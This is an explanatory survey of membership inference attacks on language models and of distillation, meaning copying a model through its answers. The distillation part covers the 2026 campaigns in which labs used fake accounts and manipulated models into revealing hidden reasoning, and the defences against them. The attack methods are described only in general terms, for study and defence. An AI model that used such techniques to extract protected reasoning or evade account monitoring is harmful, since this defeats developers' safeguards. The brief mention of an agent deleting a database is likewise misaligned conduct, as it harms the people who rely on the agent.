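Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the same kinds of scores without the gap in dates. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile has a separate test set, so members and non-members came from the same sources and period. Across models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, no score had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except computer code.

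The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, while the members dated from before March 2020. These are the AUCs for the largest model.

| Score | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss compared with another model's | 0.579 | 0.796 |

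The target and its training data were the same in both columns. The newer articles contained new names and topics, so they shared less wording with the training data. About 14% of their seven-word sequences also appeared in the Pile, compared with more than 30% for the original non-members. Duan and colleagues produced the same effect without changing the dates. When they kept only medical papers that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the Pile, the AUC of Min-K% Prob rose from 0.512 to 0.792. The scores reflected how closely a text resembles the training data in general, not whether it was included in that data.

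*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that simple classifiers could reliably separate members from non-members on such benchmarks without querying the model. Suppose 60 of 100 non-members mention the year 2023 and none of 100 members do. A program that labels every text without "2023" as a member finds all the members and wrongly flags 40 non-members, for an AUC of 0.80. It would get the same result if the target model had never been trained. A membership score with an AUC of 0.72 on this benchmark may be detecting the same difference in dates, less accurately.

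The test on GPT-3 has this weakness too. All the non-member books used to set its threshold were from 2023, so it may have separated older books from newer ones. But Duan and colleagues couldn't recreate the earlier experiments exactly, and they don't claim that dates explain the whole difference.

They also found that when they replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the tests classified nearly all such texts as non-members, often more confidently than real non-members. If someone tests a discharge letter with one wrong word in it, a negative result is weak evidence about whether the hospital used that patient's letter. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, avoid the need for exact wording by questioning a model about a person and looking for facts that the questions didn't supply. Their theory assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone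 who wasn't in its data, but a model can often guess a person's nationality from a name.

### LiRA with 4,000 language models

The near-chance results could mean that the low-compute scores were poor, or that pretraining leaves little trace of any one text. To find out, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on language models, although this had seemed to require too much compute. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million texts each.

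For each experiment, the researchers drew twice as many web pages from the public C4 collection as a model needed, and trained every model on a random half of them. Members and non-members therefore differed only by chance. Each attack used 128 shadow models, since doubling that number hardly helped. The models made one pass over their data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, following a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing.

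| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, so pretraining leaves a trace, but its score never reached 0.7. The researchers had expected roughly equal results for all model sizes and couldn't fully explain why they varied. When models of different sizes all trained on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA found more members the larger the model was, so the low figure for the largest model doesn't show that large models are safe.

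Repeating the training data made membership much easier to detect. On a model with 44 million parameters, the test had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over all the data. When the researchers instead trained the model for two passes over half the data, the same amount of text in total, the AUC was 0.744. On the model with 140 million parameters, ten passes over the full data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Longer texts and texts used late in training were also easier to detect.

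For many texts, the membership verdict was close to random and could change with the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were, compared with the 500 expected from guessing. If 1% of the texts tested had been members, evidence of this strength would have given each of the top texts only about a 2.4% chance of being a member.

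None of the 713 members was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership success and extraction. A membership test can detect an increase in a passage's probability that is too small to make extraction practical. For example, if training raises the probability from 1 in 10⁴⁰ to 1 in 10³⁸, a membership test may detect the change, but the passage is still too unlikely for the model to generate in practice.

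These attacks had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including the target's exact design and unlimited data from the same source as its training data. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well attacks with fewer resources could do in this setting. The limit is less certain for today's commercial models, which are far larger and may be trained on some texts many times.

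### Stronger tests on fine-tuned models

Most of the stronger tests published in 2026 target fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, often in several passes, and if the base model is public, the attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with it.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use this comparison in a score called EZ-MIA:

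1. The attacker runs the text through the fine-tuned model and the base model.
2. He keeps only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong.
3. At each of these positions, he calculates how much fine-tuning changed ln(p) for the correct token.
4. He adds up the rises, adds up the falls, and divides the first total by the second.

If the changes are +0.9, +0.5 and −0.2, the score is 1.4/0.2, or 7, which suggests that the text is a member. If they are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, the score is only 1.25. Training on a text barely changes a prediction that the model already makes with confidence, which is why wrong guesses are informative and why mislabelled copies help the attacker in *Truth Serum*.

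On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The results depended heavily on how the developer fine-tuned the model. On a set of news articles, the attack found 82.6% of members when all of GPT-2's parameters were adjusted, but 1.5% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. For the larger Llama-2, it found 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters could therefore reduce this risk by using LoRA, though the researchers tried only one LoRA setting.

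*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) describes LT-MIA, an attack that trains a small network to recognize membership instead of using a fixed formula. The researchers fine-tuned ten public models on three collections of text, which gave them 540,000 examples with known membership. They trained the network on these examples and then applied it to models not used in its training. The attack also worked on three models with quite different designs, such as Mamba, which has no attention mechanism. It worked better when the training examples were more varied. With 18,000 examples in total, its AUC on new models was 0.860 if the examples came from 30 combinations of model and text, and 0.796 if they came from one.

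The fine-tuned models are still shadow models by the usual definition, although the paper presents the attack as ending the need for them. The attacker trains them only once and reuses the attack model on every target. The attack did worse on Wikipedia text when the target model was large, probably because that text was already in the base models' training data. It needs the target's scores for the entire vocabulary and a copy of the base model, so it won't work on most closed services.

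Shailesh K (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, attacks models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The attack hides between 5% and 50% of a text and measures how well the model restores it, since a model restores a memorised text easily even when much of it is missing. The target was one model with 600 million parameters, fine-tuned five times over on small collections. A version using three shadow models did almost as well as one trained on the target's own members. The experiment pooled text from all six subject areas in the test, although the abstract describes the shadow data as coming from unrelated areas, so it shows less about transfer than the abstract suggests.

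*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests membership using only the model's written answers. It turns a text into four multiple-choice questions and flags the text as a member if the model gets at least two right. The paper applies the test to fine-tuned versions of six models, including GPT-4o. With four options per question, random guessing meets this low threshold 26% of the time. A model may also answer correctly because it learned the answer from another source.

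| Attack | Source of members and non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EZ-MIA | Separate samples from the same datasets | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| LT-MIA | Separate samples from the same datasets | 0.91 on average for new models of the usual design |
| Diffusion models | The same sources, filtered for overlapping text; no blind classifier in the main comparison | 0.88, or 0.86 with shadow models |
| Pop Quiz | Texts from after the models' original training, split evenly | 0.87 on average |

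All four avoid the crude error of comparing old members with new non-members. The diffusion result is the least certain, because Duan and colleagues showed that filtering for overlap can itself make members and non-members differ. Ilić and colleagues did not test membership in pretraining data in either of their papers, and they describe it as an open problem in both.

### Pretrained models and matched texts

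Researchers have continued to propose membership scores for pretrained models. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, tests one on WikiMIA, whose members and non-members come from different periods, and on MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues built from the Pile and which avoids that gap in dates.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a stricter benchmark around OLMo 2, whose developers published all its training data. The benchmark covers pretraining, a shorter middle stage on selected high-quality data, and the final stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. The researchers matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. They also rejected non-members that shared much text with the training data. As a check, they trained a blind classifier on the words alone, which had an average AUC of 0.50.

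These are the AUCs of the three cheap scores, averaged over models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Score | Pretraining | Middle stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The zlib score, one of the oldest attacks, had an overall AUC of 0.68, the highest of 15 attacks that used no labelled examples. The best of three attacks trained on known members had the same AUC.

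The higher figures for the later stages come mostly from specially written maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the zlib score had an AUC of 0.99 for the largest OLMo 2 model. Without such problems, the better attacks averaged AUCs between 0.55 and 0.61 at every stage. The number of copies in the training data didn't explain the difference. So a membership test may work well for checking whether a developer trained on a particular set of maths problems, but poorly for checking an ordinary web page.

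*OLMo-Detect* also includes a version that does not match members to non-members. Removing the matching changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42. On web pages about maths, it raised the AUC of the loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the older results.

### Can a test prove that a model used someone's data?

A newspaper that sues a developer has to convince a judge that the developer trained its model on the newspaper's articles. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no ordinary membership test can do this, however good it becomes. The newspaper must show that its test would rarely give a positive result if the developer hadn't used the article. That false positive rate is a probability over all the models that training without the article could have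 produced. An outsider can't estimate it, because they don't know the rest of the training data and retraining a large model even once would cost far too much.

Testing the same model on other articles that it can't have seen doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of the models trained without the article would, by chance, give it a loss of 0, and the other half a loss of 1. All other unseen articles get a loss of 1. If the newspaper treats any loss below 0.5 as proof, it has a 50% chance of accusing an innocent developer, but a check on thousands of other unseen articles would find a false positive rate of zero. In practice, the other articles usually also differ in date or style. Zhang and colleagues accept that careful matching reduces these differences, but say that the resulting test has little power and that few people could use it.

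Another proposal is to test a whole collection of texts at once, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose members score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members on average. For a single text, this gives an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. With 10,000 texts in each group, the gap between the averages is about seven standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) describes a version that combines many scores. The attacker trains a classifier to separate half of the suspect texts from half of a set that was certainly not in the training data, then checks whether it also separates the remaining halves.

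But a small difference in style adds up in the same way, and Wu and Cao warn that this can cause many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues argue that an author who compares a published book with unpublished drafts may still get a false alarm, because publication itself changes what other people write. Reviewers and fans quote the published version and never the drafts, so a model could prefer the published wording without having trained on the book.

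They recommend planting a canary instead. Before publishing an article, the newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to it. Later it ranks the number among all billion possibilities, as in *The Secret Sharer*, or estimates the rank from a random sample. If the model's training had nothing to do with the number, the chance that it ranks among the best k of N possibilities is at most

k / N

For the top 1,000 of a billion, this is one in a million. No one has to retrain the model or find comparable articles.

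The newspaper has to plan ahead, so the method doesn't help with anything it has already published. It also needs a service that reveals enough about the model's probabilities to rank the numbers. If another website copies the article with its number, a high rank no longer shows that the developer took the article from the newspaper. A number that appears only once may also affect the model too little to detect.

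Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. An owner can add a watermark, a hidden pattern to test for later, but this also has to happen before publication. The owner can instead extract a long passage from the model, which works for existing publications, but only if the model has memorised them.

A developer may also try to rebut a correct accusation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner can forge a training log in which the model reaches its final state without the disputed record. The paper concludes that a membership test alone would not settle the matter in court.

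## Copying language models through their answers, 2019 to 2026

A company can copy the abilities of a rival's language model without access to its parameters by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The resulting substitute model has to perform the target's tasks, which is harder than sharing the target's mistakes, the only requirement for substitutes that attackers use to craft deceptive inputs.

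Distillation is also an ordinary engineering method. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the German company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models, and that OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its own models. The disputes are about distilling someone else's model without permission.

### What the substitute learns from

At each position in a text, the target gives every token v a probability q(v), and the substitute gives it p(v). The distillation loss at that position is

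loss = −Σ q(v) × ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose a hospital's model has written "The patient was admitted with", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Target | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| pain | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| fever | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The loss is 0.99, and training can lower it to 0.90 by making the substitute match the target. From this one position, the substitute learns that "pain" is three times as likely as "fever". Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who popularised the method in 2015, raised the temperature of both models during training so that such small probabilities counted for more.

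Most commercial services return only text, so the attacker sees one word drawn from the target's probabilities. If that word is "pneumonia", the loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92, and the attacker learns nothing about how the other two words compare. Over many answers to the same prompt, the words would appear in the right proportions and the average loss would come to the same 0.99. But measuring the 10% for "fever" to within roughly one percentage point would take about 900 answers. Attackers usually collect one answer to each of many prompts instead. A practical advantage of text is that it works even if the two models divide words into different tokens.

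### Cheap copies of narrow models

In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues copied image classifiers without knowing what data they had been trained on. They sent each target 60,000 photographs from ImageNet and trained a copy on the confidence scores it returned. A classifier of 256 kinds of object was about 79% accurate and its copy about 75%. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the figures were about 77% and 68%. The photographs were partly related to the task, because ImageNet contains many birds, and the copies started from networks already trained on ImageNet. The researchers also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

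Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues copied language models through their answers in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020). They targeted versions of BERT, a Google language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. Some of their queries were random strings of words, and others used text from Wikipedia. They estimated the cost of the attacks from the prices of commercial services.

| Task | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Cost |
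|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $393 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage (F1 score) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |

On the first two tasks, training on the target's labels instead of its probabilities lowered the accuracy of the Wikipedia copies by less than 1 percentage point. The attack worked much less well when the copy didn't start from a pretrained model, because a model can't learn English from random words. A pretrained copy had already learned English and only needed to learn the target's decision boundaries.

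### Style without ability

Three years later, many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT the same way, by fine-tuning small open models on its conversations. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with up to 13 billion parameters. The copies looked good at first, with human raters judging about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

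Tests with checkable answers gave different results. These are the shares of factual questions that models answered correctly on the Natural Questions benchmark.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model before imitation | 20% |
| After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 15% |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% |

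Broad imitation had taught the model to write confident, well-organised answers, which the raters liked, but had made it less accurate about facts. Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying everything ChatGPT could do would take an enormous amount of data or a much stronger starting model.

### What reasoning traces added

From 2024, developers released models that write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the reasoning, or trace, can run to thousands of tokens and includes the choice of method, the false starts and the checks. A substitute model trained on the trace can therefore learn to imitate each step as well as the answer.

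DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, demonstrated the effect with its own R1 model in January 2025. It fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning produced with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American maths competition. The same open model solved only 47.0% when trained instead with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers found by trial and error.

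Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. This raised its correct answers on the 30 AIME problems from 8 to 15, even before they added a technique that made it think for longer.

These results don't overturn the 2023 finding, because the starting models were much stronger, already knew a lot of mathematics, and trained on a narrow kind of task. But the results do mean that the number of answers an attacker collects is a poor guide to what the attacker gains. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, says the student's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs obtained and the attacker's computing power, and treats reasoning text as one of the most urgent concerns.

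### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Google said one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In a memo to the US Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of disguising its access in order to copy American models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reports much larger figures for Claude, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek included requests to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half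 its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of a campaign to extract responses from Claude. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) puts the number at 28 million. By September the reported numbers had grown again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports further attacks since February by seven labs based in China. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), however, counts five campaigns, with nearly 200 million exchanges in total, 151 million of them attributed to Alibaba.

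Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the labs got access through resellers who ran large networks of fake accounts. Some labs bought records of other people's conversations with American models. Others sent their own users' requests to Claude without telling the users, and kept the answers for training. If a doctor had typed a patient's details into such a service, those details could have ended up in a training set that neither the doctor nor the hospital knew about.

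The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

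OpenAI followed on 30 September by disclosing a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the campaign began with low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. The campaign was far smaller than those Anthropic describes, but reasoning traces are worth more per request than ordinary answers.

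According to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. OpenAI's latest figures are from 20 November.

### Dates that don't fit

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve didn't exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, which kept the same names, so the table compares the list with each version's release date.

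| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed models available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | The same |
| V3, first update | 24 March 2025 | Also Claude 3.7 |
| R1, update | 28 May 2025 | Also two Gemini 2.5 previews, probably "GPT-4 Nano" and, for six days, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Also Grok 4 and, for about two weeks, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
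| V3.2, experimental version | 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the same day |

OpenAI never released models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Later versions could explain most of the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared well after mid-2025. Either the period is wrong or the agencies listed every model DeepSeek had used and linked them all to its two best-known products. At most three of the twelve could have helped train the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

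This also weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out data obtained through distillation. That figure is for the original V3, and at least nine of the listed models came too late to supply any of its data. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

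Other entries raise similar doubts. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but M2 was released in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so the entry makes sense only for an update to M2. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use, so training on its answers needs no fake accounts. The companies may still have distilled American models, but these errors make the advisory unreliable on which model was distilled from which.

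Its broadest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' work, goes beyond the published numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much the wider Chinese AI sector relies on distillation. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the two, not just counting requests.

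### Attribution and replies

Anthropic described the kinds of evidence that led it to each company in February, including shared payment methods, internet addresses, and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI published less. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity and that the rest might be unrelated. As Johnson noted, OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this, and it told his publication that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

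Some support comes from outside the two companies and is independent of OpenAI's statement. The Stack reported on *Stolen Thoughts*, a paper in which eight researchers from seven institutions describe a way to recover hidden reasoning from American models. Their work suggested that Moonshot may have used a similar method, though the coverage makes no stronger claim than that. It also implicated Z.AI's model GLM-5.2.

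China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry's description of distillation is accurate, but it doesn't address the accusations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

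The companies have said little. A year earlier, during peer review of R1 at *Nature*, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment by then, but they quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called such allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation but reported no answer.

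Both sides have interests at stake. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, saying that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends in significant part on copied capabilities.

### Terms of use and copyright

Distillation without permission usually breaks the terms of use that customers accept, but Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that it doesn't infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. Copyright requires a human author, as a US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so it generally doesn't protect a model's answers. Distillation also copies how a model behaves, and copyright doesn't protect methods or functions.

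The argument has limits. If an answer contains a memorised passage from a novel, the novelist's copyright in that passage remains, no matter who collected the answer. Fraud and the use of stolen cards are illegal regardless of what the answers are for. A claim based on terms of use works best against someone who accepted them, and a lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted them. The developer would then have a weaker case against the company that benefited most.

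### Watching accounts and altering answers

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and the 16,000 prompts OpenAI saw in July averaged four per user. Developers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the copying by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests.

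Measures against copying also burden innocent customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because attackers had exploited those routes most. The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, but a hospital that connects all its wards on the same day would look much the same.

The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, to make the answers less useful as training data. Research on this began with classifiers. *Prediction Poisoning* (2020), by the same team as *Knockoff Nets*, changed a model's confidences to mislead a copy's training, and raised the copy's error rate by a factor of up to 85 with little effect on ordinary users. A text answer has fewer places to hide such changes. False alarms are a bigger problem. A customer who is wrongly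 blocked can complain, but one who is given subtly worse answers may not notice and may act on them, which could be dangerous if the customer is a doctor. According to the agencies, copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers now commonly show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In an OpenAI study that Webindia123 describes, models trained on exact reasoning traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries, and they kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning. Showing only summaries therefore reduces what a copier gains, though the summaries may still help.

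*Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI's announcement of 20 November, describes the company's other protections. The service scans outputs for leaked reasoning and discards earlier reasoning if a user edits the conversation that led to it. OpenAI tested two versions of its model with automated attacks that adapted to the defences.

| Reasoning the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
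|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement, but low rates matter less to an attacker who can make many attempts. At 0.2%, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces, twice as many as *s1* needed, if OpenAI didn't block the accounts first. The success rate of the best method also matters more than the average to an attacker who can test many methods and reuse the ones that work. Anthropic's September report describes a lab that tested over 12,000 different requests for hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

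O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it. He concedes that it isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but says it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Someone who can read it may stop an AI agent before it deletes a database, instead of finding out afterwards from the results. OpenAI can still monitor the full reasoning on its own computers, but customers lose this warning, and they know best what they asked the agent to do.

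### Watermarks that survive distillation

A watermark can later provide evidence that a model was copied, but it doesn't prevent copying. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a new division at every position, and the model favours green tokens too slightly for readers to notice. A substitute trained on enough of this text learns a weaker form of the same preference.

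Suppose a developer has a suspect model write 10,000 tokens, and 52% are green. Chance would give 50%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the excess is four standard errors. A model never trained on watermarked text would produce an excess this large about once in 30,000 tests. Tom Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), detected such traces with a false alarm probability below 1 in 100,000 when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. They had access to the suspect model's parameters, as anyone would with an open-weight model.

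For classifiers, Krishna and colleagues tried giving wrong answers to about 0.1% of queries and keeping a list of them. The model's owner can then identify a copy that repeats those mistakes, but legitimate users get wrong answers at the same rate. The researchers warned that an attacker could remove the mistakes by making a second copy from the first.

Text watermarks have a similar weakness. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Leyi Pan and colleagues (2025) removed them by paraphrasing the answers before training, or by estimating the preference the copy had inherited from the watermark and cancelling it when the trained copy generates text. The second method kept most of what the copy had learned and needed little extra computing.
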